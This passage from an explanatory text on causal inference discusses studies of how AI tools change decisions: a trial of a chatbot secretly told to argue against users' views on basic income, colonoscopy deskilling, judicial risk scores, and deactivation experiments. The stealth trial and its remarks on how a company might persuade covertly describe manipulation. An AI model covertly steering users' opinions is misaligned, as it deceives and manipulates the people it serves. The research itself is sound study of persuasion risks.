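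The delay also kept early dropouts from making the groups unequal. Of the 4,423 people who enrolled, 3,196 stayed active enough to qualify for the lottery. If the researchers had randomized people at sign-up, more than a quarter of each group would have dropped out within weeks, possibly for different reasons in different groups. The early dropouts still narrowed the population to which the results apply. It was already narrow, because only about one in 1,100 of the 4.97 million voters the researchers emailed had enrolled.

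### Three groups, two of them identical until the last day

The researchers sorted people into blocks of 20 with similar opinions and habits, then randomly assigned nine from each block to the stealth group, seven to the control group and four to the single-shot group.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat during the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Told to argue against the user's view on UBI | About autumn |
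| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |
| Single-shot | 632 | Unmodified | Openly persuasive, about UBI |

The stealth instruction was for the chatbot to raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. Supporters of UBI heard arguments against it, opponents heard arguments for it, and a coin flip decided which side neutral people heard. The researchers therefore scored everyone's opinion by how far it moved towards their assigned side. They also assigned sides to people with an unmodified chatbot, so that regression to the mean would affect all the groups alike.

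Until the final survey, the control and single-shot groups had the same experience, so the researchers could pool them into one comparison group of 1,738. The survey asked for people's views on UBI before and after the embedded chat. Before the chat, the two groups differed by only 0.009 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.037). Pooling shrank the standard error of the stealth effect by about a tenth compared with using the control group alone. After the chat, the two groups were no longer alike, so the researchers compared the single-shot group with the control group only.

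### How rarely the subject came up

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered UBI at least once. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of their conversations, and the sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat.

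The researchers had chosen UBI because it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs and bills. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and abortion in 0.04%, so a chatbot with secret views on abortion would rarely have had a chance to argue for them. Ruth, however, talks about her job most evenings. A chatbot with hidden instructions about resigning would have a chance to act on them in nearly every conversation with her.

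### The intention-to-treat effect

The *intention-to-treat effect* is the difference between the groups the lottery assigned people to, whether or not they received the treatment. Here it compares the whole stealth group, including everyone whose chatbot never mentioned UBI, with the whole pooled control group. This is the right comparison for predicting what a company would gain by changing its chatbot's instructions, because the company can't choose which users bring up the economy either.

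| | Effect on three-question UBI index (standard deviations) | Effect on support for paying $1,500 a month (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and both effects are towards the side the chatbot argued for. On the original five-point scale, the stealth chatbot moved people by about 0.05 points, and the open conversation moved people by 0.49.

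The stealth effect is statistically significant in the one-sided test that the researchers had registered (p = 0.025). In the more usual two-sided test, the p-value would be right at the 0.05 threshold. A trial this precise has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.05 in a two-sided test, so an estimate of 0.034 is borderline. The trial gives much better evidence against a large effect than for a small one, because the top of the interval, 0.069, is a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

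### From assignment to exposure: the Wald ratio

If only about half the stealth group heard the chatbot's case, the effect on those who did should be larger than 0.034. The *Wald ratio*, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, estimates it by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in exposure between the groups:

Wald ratio = intention-to-treat effect / difference in exposure = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

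This is the same division as in an encouragement design, with the hidden instruction in place of the invitation. Out of every 100 people in the stealth group, the instruction caused 51 to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued their assigned side, and it moved them by x on average. It didn't affect whether the other 49 heard the case, so we assume it didn't move them. The average over all 100 is then 0.51x + 0.49 × 0 = 0.034, which gives x ≈ 0.067. Working from unrounded figures, Velez and colleagues report 0.068 (0.000 to 0.136).

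The 51 points are lower than the 60% because a mention of UBI counts only if the chatbot argued the assigned side. The 51 points also cover only people who answered the final survey. Among everyone assigned to the stealth group, 44% had such a conversation. About 1% of people with an unmodified chatbot also had one, because that chatbot occasionally argued the same side without being instructed to.

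The calculation relies on the same two assumptions as an encouragement design. The first, the *exclusion restriction*, is that the instruction changed opinions only by producing these conversations, which probably isn't quite true. Roughly 16% of the stealth group came across UBI only in conversations that didn't count, for instance because the chatbot hedged. If those conversations also changed opinions, the numerator includes their effect but the denominator omits them, so 0.068 is too high. The second assumption, *monotonicity*, is that the instruction never prevented anyone from hearing the case. This is easy to accept because so few people heard it from the unmodified chatbot. The ratio applies only to people whose exposure depended on the instruction.

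Low exposure explains only a small part of the gap between the stealth effect (0.034) and the effect of the open conversation (0.36). Correcting for it doubles the stealth effect to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

### Comparing people who heard the arguments with people who didn't

It might seem simpler to compare the people whose chatbot raised UBI with those whose chatbot didn't. But the lottery didn't decide who those people were. The chatbot mentioned UBI to people who talked about jobs, money or automation, and some of them may have liked the idea already, perhaps because they had just lost a job. Suppose the modified chatbot argues for UBI, and half its users ever discuss money with it:

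| | Support UBI with the unmodified chatbot | Support UBI with the modified chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss money (half of users) | 60% | 62% |
| Never discuss money (half of users) | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 50% | 51% |

The intention-to-treat effect is 1 point. Dividing it by the 50-point difference in exposure (0.5) gives 2 points, the true effect on those who heard the arguments. Comparing exposed with unexposed users of the modified chatbot gives 62 − 40 = 22 points, but nearly all of that difference existed before the chatbot argued for anything.

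Adjusting for other information about the users may not help much. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) took 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook, set the control groups aside, and tried to recover the results by comparing users who had seen an ad with eligible users who hadn't. They used two methods to adjust for over 5,000 facts about each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median effect in the randomized experiments was an increase of 5%. The median estimate was 24% with one method and 64% with the other. Facebook chooses whom to show an ad partly by predicting who will respond, so the two groups may have differed more than they would in other settings. Even so, a researcher with only chat logs and a questionnaire shouldn't expect to do better.

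To study exposure more fairly, Velez and colleagues replayed everyone's conversations from the first four weeks with the persuasive instruction switched on, and counted how often the chatbot would have raised UBI. Because the conversations came before the lottery, the researchers could compare stealth and control users with similar predicted exposure and still rely on random assignment.

The third of stealth users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but the effect on their opinions was no larger. The researchers take this as a sign that the extra exposure did nothing, but the data are too limited to support that. If every persuasive conversation had counted equally, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third. It was hard to detect an effect of 0.034 even in the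 whole sample, so the trial couldn't have detected such a small difference between the thirds.

### Weekly measurements and fading

Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks included one of the three UBI questions. The stealth group's answers differed from the pooled control group's by between −0.020 and 0.023 standard deviations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The surveys showed no sign of an effect building up over time, but they were unlikely to detect one. When only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject, an effect of 0.07 standard deviations on each of those people would have moved the group's average by about 0.02, roughly one standard error.

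The open conversation had another advantage because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended, while many stealth users had last heard about UBI days or weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before they completed the survey, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.099, three times the overall figure. For openings within seven days, it was 0.059. These results are only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined who was in these subgroups.

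An earlier pilot on the same platform shows how fast such effects can fade. For nine days in July, the researchers paid people to discuss social media's effect on mental health with the chatbot, which either argued discreetly that the effect is good or gave a balanced account. The two groups' opinions differed by 0.17 standard deviations at the time, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 at the end of September. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI had faded at the same rate, it would have fallen from 0.36 to about 0.06 over nine weeks. The researchers had planned a second final survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small. The often-quoted ratio of ten to one therefore compares an effect measured within minutes with one that had already partly worn off, and nobody knows what the ratio would have been a month later.

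### A changed assistant and a forced conversation

The two effects in the trial also have different baselines:

stealth effect = Y(eight weeks with the modified chatbot) − Y(eight weeks with the unmodified chatbot)

open effect = Y(persuasive chat in a survey) − Y(chat about autumn in a survey)

The stealth effect estimates what a company could achieve by secretly changing its chatbot, while the open effect estimates what an argument achieves once someone is exposed to it. These are different quantities, so neither estimate is a failed attempt to measure the other. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, then measure whether they accept it. In those experiments,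 chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Newer models are more persuasive than the advertisements, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). Outside an experiment, though, people still have to start a conversation with a chatbot before its arguments can persuade them.

The gap between 0.034 and 0.36 shouldn't be attributed to secrecy, because the open chat was also longer, stayed on one subject and came immediately before the measurement. The chatbot in the social media pilot also hid its aim, yet it moved people five times as far as the stealth chatbot did on UBI. The pilot's subject and comparator were different, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that getting people to discuss the subject properly mattered more than whether the chatbot hid its motive.

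A much larger set of survey experiments shows how much depends on whether people hear the chatbot out. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it in writing with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rate it again. In the first two studies, the AI shifted opinions by about 14 points more than a control chat on a non-political subject, while champion debaters shifted them by about 8 points more. The researchers paid people around £12 an hour and excluded anyone who left before the persuasion started or failed a check that they were engaging with it. Because almost everyone was exposed to the persuasion, being assigned to the AI had nearly the same effect as hearing it out.

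The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) when the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to get people to have long text conversations without paying them.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections sent voters text messages from an AI chatbot, and 1.7% of the voters replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by the full 14 points, the average across all targeted voters would have moved by about a quarter of a point.

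Tadepalli also argues that AI messaging didn't work in those elections, because Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls had predicted. That argument has no counterfactual baseline, since Republicans might have done just as badly, or even worse, without the advertisements.

### What users noticed

Users of the stealth chatbot barely changed their opinions about UBI, but they did become more suspicious of the chatbot. Compared with the control group, they agreed more that it was trying to persuade them, by 0.128 standard deviations (0.038 to 0.218), and that it felt biased, by 0.120 (0.033 to 0.207). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.113 in each case. Their suspicion rose nearly four times as much as their opinions about UBI shifted. These effects are small, and far below those for the open chat, which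 people rated 1.55 standard deviations higher on intent to persuade than the chat about autumn.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried this could lose customers, but their evidence is mixed. Stealth users trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. However, everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, so people had a reason to stay even if they had grown wary. We therefore can't tell from this trial how many would have left without the payment.

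### Payment, dropouts and a single subject

Payment probably affected exposure as well. The stealth group averaged about eight conversations a week, not far below the number needed for the bonus, and people may have started some of them only for the money. More conversations gave the chatbot more chances to bring up UBI, though people may have given little attention to the ones they started for the bonus.

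Participants also knew that they were in a study and had been warned in the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information. The weekly surveys included questions about UBI, which may have made participants wary when the chatbot mentioned it, in addition to any effect the repeated questions had on their opinions.

Of the 3,160 people in the lottery, 2,566 answered the final UBI questions, about 81% of each group. Equal rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people left each group, so the researchers compared those who remained on 20 characteristics and found no sign of a difference. They couldn't check how the missing people's opinions had changed. If the stealth chatbot had irritated them and pushed them 0.15 standard deviations away from its side, its average effect across everyone would be about zero (0.81 × 0.034 − 0.19 × 0.15 ≈ 0). Cancelling the 0.36 effect in the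 same way would take a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is implausible.

In two of the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, dropout rates differed between groups. The researchers therefore calculated *Lee bounds* by removing the highest or lowest scorers from the group with the higher response rate until the rates matched. This gave a worst and a best case, and the AI still beat the human persuaders in the worst case.

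The features added in September don't bias the comparison between the groups, because everyone got them. But because of them, the trial estimates the effect of a hidden instruction in a chatbot that also encourages people to talk about the economy, rather than in an otherwise ordinary one. The researchers calculate that reaching as many people without the new features would have taken another 11 weeks. The effect over eight weeks of ordinary use is therefore probably smaller than 0.034.

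A determined company might get a larger effect, though, by having the chatbot raise a subject more often or by training the model to persuade instead of only instructing it, at a greater risk of getting caught. The researchers expect weaker effects on issues where people's minds are made up, but they tested only UBI, and even there the effect depended on which side people were on. The stealth chatbot moved opponents of UBI by 0.057 and supporters by 0.022, perhaps because praise was easier to slip into a conversation than criticism. In the open chat, supporters moved more than opponents, by 0.42 compared with 0.22.

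The control group also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what these voters would have thought without one. By the time of the lottery, everyone had used the platform for weeks. Many had used other chatbots before joining it and could keep using them.

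## How past use of a tool changes decisions made without it

In late 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Over the following months, their doctors found growths less often in examinations without the AI than they had before the centres introduced it. If the AI caused this decline, then people who have used a tool decide differently without it than they would have if they had never had it. Researchers estimating Y(no AI) would then have to say which of these two decisions they mean.

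### The Polish endoscopists

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined the records of 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Once the centres had the AI, it switched itself on or off depending on the date, so the researchers had three sets of examinations:

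| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI | 734 | 25.3% |

After the AI was introduced, doctors' adenoma detection rate without it fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Their rate with the AI was 2.9 points higher than without it in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than before it was introduced. Either difference could be due to chance. If both are real, the AI helped doctors who had got used to it but still left them finding fewer adenomas than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomized trials may have exaggerated the AI's benefits, because past use of the AI may have lowered detection in the groups without it.

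However, the 6-point fall comes from a before-and-after comparison. The dates determined which examinations used the AI after it was introduced, but nobody randomized its introduction. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. The patients may have differed too. Adjusting for their age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers didn't know why 37% of them had come for an examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal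 variation to the possible causes.

Regression to the mean may also have contributed. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0%. At the other two centres, they fell from 22.9% to 19.0% and from 21.7% to 20.9%.

Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors who rely on an AI to spot growths may give more attention to other parts of the examination.

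Later studies haven't found the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss may wear off once doctors stop using it. But the Norwegian doctors all went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones took well over a year, so what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

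*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no decline in adenoma detection during examinations without AI over three years at a Japanese centre. None of these studies randomly assigned some doctors to work without AI throughout, so they can't show how doctors who never had it would have performed over the same period.

### Global, immediate, habituation and skilling effects

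*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that separate past use from present use. Let Y(past, now) be people's average outcome, where "past" is whether they had the tool for all their earlier decisions or for none, and "now" is whether they have it for this one.

global effect = Y(always, on) − Y(never, off)

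immediate effect = Y(never, on) − Y(never, off)

habituation effect = Y(always, on) − Y(never, on)

skilling effect = Y(always, off) − Y(never, off)

The global effect compares constant use with no use. The immediate effect is what the tool does the first time someone has it, and the habituation effect is how much that changes with repeated use. The skilling effect is what past use does to a decision made without the tool. A negative skilling effect is usually called deskilling.

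Here are invented success rates for the same kind of decision, all measured in the same month:

| | Without the tool now | With the tool now |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it before | 60% | 70% |
| Always used it before | 54% | 66% |

The effects, in percentage points, are:

- global: 66 − 60 = +6
- immediate: 70 − 60 = +10
- habituation: 66 − 70 = −4
- skilling: 54 − 60 = −6

The immediate and habituation effects always add up to the global effect, here 10 − 4 = 6.

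A researcher who switched the tool on and off for habitual users would measure 66 − 54 = 12 points, twice the global effect. Six of those points are the users' advantage over people who never had the tool. The other six are the harm that using it has done to their unaided decisions, which the researcher would count as a benefit of the tool. In general,

on–off difference for habitual users = global effect − skilling effect

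Comparing decisions with the tool on and off can also underestimate its influence. Wang and Baiocchi wrote about decisions with better and worse outcomes, but the same subtraction works for a decision like Ruth's. Suppose 20% of employees who never had a chatbot plan to resign, compared with 32% of habitual users and 30% of habitual users who have just lost access. The global effect is 12 percentage points, but the on–off difference is only 2, because most of the chatbot's influence persists after people lose access. If Ruth's chatbot went offline tonight and she still planned to resign, we would learn little about its influence over the past eight weeks.

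Estimating the effects separately also helps decide what to do about a tool. A global effect of +6 could come from an immediate effect of +10 that partly wears off, as above, or from an immediate effect of −4 followed by a habituation effect of +10. In the first case, users may have begun to trust the tool too much or to ignore it, and Wang and Baiocchi suggest retraining them or offering the tool only for decisions where it helps most. In the second, users need practice with the tool before using it on real patients.

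To measure habituation, researchers need to compare habitual users with first-time users in the same month. Suppose the tool raises success by 14 points in the first month and by 6 in the fifth for people who use it throughout. If people who start in the fifth month gain 10 points, then repeated use accounts for 4 points of the 8-point drop, and the other 4 have another cause, such as easier cases or more experienced staff.

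### Spillover between one person's decisions

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials published between January 2023 and June 2026. They used an AI research tool to find and screen the trials and checked the extracted data by hand. Every trial included people who used an algorithm more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lingered after people no longer had it. In 117 trials, the same people made some decisions with the algorithm and others without it. Researchers alternated whole periods with and without the algorithm in 65 of these trials and assigned it decision by decision in the other 52.

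Assigning a tool case by case lets each person serve as their own comparison, so differences in ability between people matter less. But it assumes that using the tool in one case doesn't affect decisions in the next. In the example above, suppose a random half of each person's cases come with the tool, and that half the exposure changes people's habits half as much. They would succeed in 68% of cases with the tool, midway between 70% and 66%, and in 57% without it, midway between 60% and 54%. The estimated effect would be 11 points, nearly twice the global effect of 6.

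Spillover can also make the estimate too low. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people follow a tool more often as they see more of it, but past use doesn't affect their decisions without it. The error in a long trial is then

error = −(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of cases with the tool, a is how often its recommendation is right, and b is how much constant exposure raises the chance that people follow it. If p is 0.5, a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, the error is −0.06, so the trial underestimates the global effect by 6 points. People who see the tool in half their cases are 10 points less likely to follow it than people who always see it. With two options to choose from, following the tool makes someone right 80% of the time and going against it makes them right 20% of the time, a difference of 60 points. The trial therefore misses 60% of 10 points.

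### A risk score shown to a judge

In a Dane County, Wisconsin court, researchers assigned a tool case by case. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signed promise to return or must deposit cash. For every case, clerks calculated risk scores based on age and criminal history, along with a recommendation. They gave the judge the printout only when the case number was even. The court numbered cases in the order they arrived, so the assignment was close to random.

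*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases, counting only the first arrest of anyone who appeared more than once. The judge accepted a signed promise in 74.4% of cases with the printout and 74.8% without it. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), found that the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made no fewer mistakes.

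These comparisons assume that the odd-numbered cases show how the judge would decide without risk scores. But the judge had read hundreds of printouts by the end. A judge who learns from printouts which criminal records lead to a high score could apply that knowledge to cases without one. The two groups of cases would then look alike even if the scores had changed how the judge decided all of them.

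Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that people like to apply one consistent policy, so a judge who gets a score in only half the cases may pay it little attention. In their simplest model, a judge ignores the scores until the share of cases with a score passes some threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that supplies scores in half the cases will find no effect, although the same judge would follow every recommendation if all cases came with scores. The judge in Dane County evidently didn't ignore the scores completely, but might have followed them more often if they had come with every case. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less after seeing many high-risk scores, or after seeing the scores prove wrong.

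Imai and colleagues tested whether printouts in earlier cases affected later decisions. They used a *conditional randomization test*, which repeatedly reshuffles which earlier cases had a printout and checks whether the actual link between printouts and later decisions is stronger than chance would produce. They found no significant evidence of spillover (p = 0.71). They knew the date of each hearing but not the order within a day, and they acknowledged that the test might be too weak to detect spillover.

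Even a stronger test of this kind could miss the most important spillover, a lasting change in how the judge decides. The test compares times when the judge had recently seen more scores with times when the judge had seen fewer, but over any long period the judge saw scores in about half of all cases. If the first few weeks of printouts permanently changed the judge's decisions, the change would affect nearly all later cases equally, and reshuffling wouldn't reveal it. Counting only first arrests wouldn't solve this, because it prevents spillover between two hearings of the same defendant, but the judge also remembers other people's cases. To detect a lasting change, researchers would need judges who never saw a score.

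### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that randomizes people instead of cases and includes all four combinations of past and present use. In an ordinary *stepped wedge* trial, groups receive a treatment one after another until everyone has it. Their *stepped double wedge* adds groups that lose the treatment one after another, as well as people who always have it and people who never do.

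Suppose a trial has 1,000 people and lasts five months, and everyone makes one decision a month. Wang and Baiocchi give a formula for dividing people between the arms so that the worst possible error is as small as it can be. It produces roughly these numbers:

| Arm | People | What it provides in month five |
|---|---|---|
| Never has the tool | 148 | Decisions by people who have never used it |
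| Always has the tool | 124 | Decisions by habitual users |
| Gets the tool in month two, three, four or five | 97, 100, 106 and 121 | The last 121 are using it for the first time |
| Starts with the tool and loses it in month two, three, four or five | 69, 71, 76 and 88 | The last 88 have just lost it |

With the success rates from the earlier example, the four groups in the last column would succeed in about 60%, 66%, 70% and 54% of their decisions. Each of the four effects is the difference between two of these rates. In earlier months, people can also be counted in arms other than their own. In month three, for example, those who won't get the tool until month four or five still count as never having used it, and those who will lose it later still count as habitual users.

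By month five, the double wedge estimates the global effect less precisely than a simple trial that gives the tool to 500 people throughout and withholds it from the other 500. The simple trial uses all 1,000 people for the estimate, while the double wedge uses only the 272 who always or never had the tool. To match the simple trial's precision in that month, the double wedge would need about 3.7 times as many people.

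The skilling effect is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the 88 people who have just lost the tool. In month five its margin of error would be about ±13 points, far too wide to distinguish an effect of −6 from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size in that month alone, the trial would need about 9,700 people. Researchers could reduce that number by combining several months or collecting more decisions from each person, but a person's decisions tend to resemble one another, so ten decisions from one doctor provide less information than one decision from each of ten doctors.

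A small trial may estimate a tool's global effect more accurately with case-by-case assignment, even though that design is biased. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of people who come to follow a tool more as they use it, the double wedge needed about 175 people to be more accurate than case-by-case assignment if constant exposure made them 20 percentage points more likely to follow the tool, and about 3,700 if it made them only 5 points more likely. The median trial in their review had 89 people. But case-by-case assignment can't separate the four effects without further assumptions about how habits form, however many people take part.

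### Chatbots that change or remember their users

Wang and Baiocchi assume that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, doesn't adapt to the person using it, and recommends a single decision. They acknowledge that large language models break all three assumptions.

If the developer updates a chatbot in month three, habitual users in month five formed their habits partly on the old version, while first-time users have used only the new one, so the difference between them no longer reflects repeated use alone. Comparing people who always had access with people who never did still makes sense, but it measures the effect of having that product, updates included, over those particular months. Keeping one version throughout the trial would solve the problem, but by the end the trial might be testing a version that nobody else uses.

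After eight weeks, Ruth knows her chatbot better, and its memory holds more information about her. The habituation effect combines these two changes. Researchers could separate them by erasing the chatbot's memory for a random half of habitual users just before a decision. Suppose 66% of habitual users succeed with the memory intact and 61% without it, compared with 70% of first-time users. The users' own habits then account for −9 points and the memory for +5, giving a habituation effect of −4.

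A chatbot also may not recommend anything specific. It might list reasons for and against resigning, and the list would depend on how Ruth asked. Models of how often people follow a tool are hard to apply when it isn't clear what counts as following it. The four effects don't have this problem, since researchers can compare what people decided without defining what the chatbot advised.

Ruth's decision also differs from a judge's or a doctor's because she can make it only once. If more chatbot users than non-users resign in the first four months, the users and non-users still in their jobs in month five are no longer comparable, and a trial limited to them could give the wrong answer. Researchers could instead count everyone who had resigned by the end of month five. That count would measure the global effect, but it couldn't isolate the effect of having or losing the chatbot in month five,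 because most of the resignations would have come earlier.

Finally, the design assumes that people don't act differently because they expect to gain or lose the tool later. As with delayed access, this may not hold for a chatbot. If Ruth learned on Friday that she would lose her chatbot on Monday, she might spend the weekend asking it repeatedly for a final answer about her job. Keeping the date from her would mean cutting her off without warning, possibly in the middle of a personal crisis.

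## Keeping some people off the tool

Researchers can estimate what Ruth would have decided after eight weeks without a chatbot by studying a holdout cohort, a group that goes without one for eight weeks while other people use it. If the members have never used a chatbot, their decisions estimate what users would have decided if they had never started. If the members are users who agreed to give it up, their decisions estimate what users would decide if they stopped now, and may still reflect habits and opinions formed while using it.

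Researchers can rarely reach people before they first use a popular product, so most of these experiments take it away from existing users. Economists have used this method, called *deactivation*, mainly to study social media.

### Six weeks without Facebook

For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to stay off one of the two platforms before the US presidential election. Meta, which owns both, showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users. Of these, 673,388 clicked, and 52,821 agreed to take part and to deactivate their accounts. The main sample included 19,857 people, about one in 530 of those invited. A parallel experiment on Instagram had 15,585 participants.

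The researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The other 73%, the control group, got $25 for staying off for one week, so the two groups differed for the remaining five. Giving the control group a short break made the groups' experiences more alike, which reduced the risk that one would drop out more often or try harder to please the researchers. During those five weeks, 15–20% of the deactivation group still used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers corrected for this with a version of the Wald ratio, so their results estimate the effect of staying off completely.

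Leaving Facebook freed about 43 minutes of phone time a day. People spent roughly 8 of those minutes on other social apps such as YouTube and Twitter, 2 on Instagram and 1 on news apps. The rest went to apps and activities the researchers didn't observe. People also reported getting slightly less political information overall, so they weren't replacing Facebook with newspapers.

| Outcome | Effect of leaving Facebook |
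|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news | −0.098 standard deviations |
| Telling true stories from misinformation | +0.042 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Political participation, mostly online | −0.167 standard deviations |
| Preferring one's own party's people to the other's | −0.031 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Voting at all | close to zero |
| Net vote for Trump (Trump = 1, Biden = −1, other = 0) | −0.026 (not significant) |

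These are the effects of leaving Facebook, so using it would have the opposite effects. For example, using it may have won Trump votes. An effect of 0.026 would result if leaving Facebook made 1.3% of Trump voters switch to Biden, which could matter in a close election. Taken alone, the result has a p-value of 0.015, but it missed the researchers' threshold once they corrected for testing many outcomes. Leaving Facebook also barely changed how favourably people rated Trump, and from that change Allcott and colleagues would have expected an effect on votes less than a third as large.

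About 20% of the control group reported voting differently than they had said in September that they would. Anyone using those intentions as the baseline would have attributed all of these changes to Facebook. The holdout shows that most of them would have happened without Facebook, or that any changes Facebook caused largely cancelled out.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced polarization on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. In 2020 the effect was no larger than 0.04 in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Facebook matters less in a presidential election because voters hear so much about politics elsewhere, or that the two studies asked about different issues. Either way, a holdout's result from one year may not apply to another.

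### Two weeks without ChatGPT

The nearest equivalent for chatbots is the trial in which Zhao and colleagues had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They screened 7,900 people and invited 1,250 who met their criteria, which included using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and being willing to abstain for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for forbidden messages.

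Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after everyone could use AI again. The reduction was larger among people with older accounts, but not among those who used ChatGPT for more hours a day.

Attrition is a concern because 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. The effect on loneliness would disappear only if the extra people missing from the one-day group had improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, and the result held when the researchers reweighted the data to account for dropouts.

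Zhao and colleagues' trial shows that researchers can keep several hundred people off chatbots for two weeks. Its larger limitation for our purposes is that it measured well-being and how people spent their time, not what they decided, so it doesn't provide a baseline for any decision.

Researchers running a trial about decisions would also have to work out which ones the chatbot might have influenced. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) suggests a way to do this. In that study, 11 knowledge workers in South Korea gave up chatbots for four days and made a diary entry when they felt the urge to use one. The study was far too small to estimate an effect, and it had no comparison group. But in a larger trial, researchers could use such diaries to identify the decisions that people would have taken to a chatbot, and compare them with similar decisions by people who still had access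 to one.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, took AI away one task at a time. They work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they knew well, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Then a virtual coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks. The quantity of interest was

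change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

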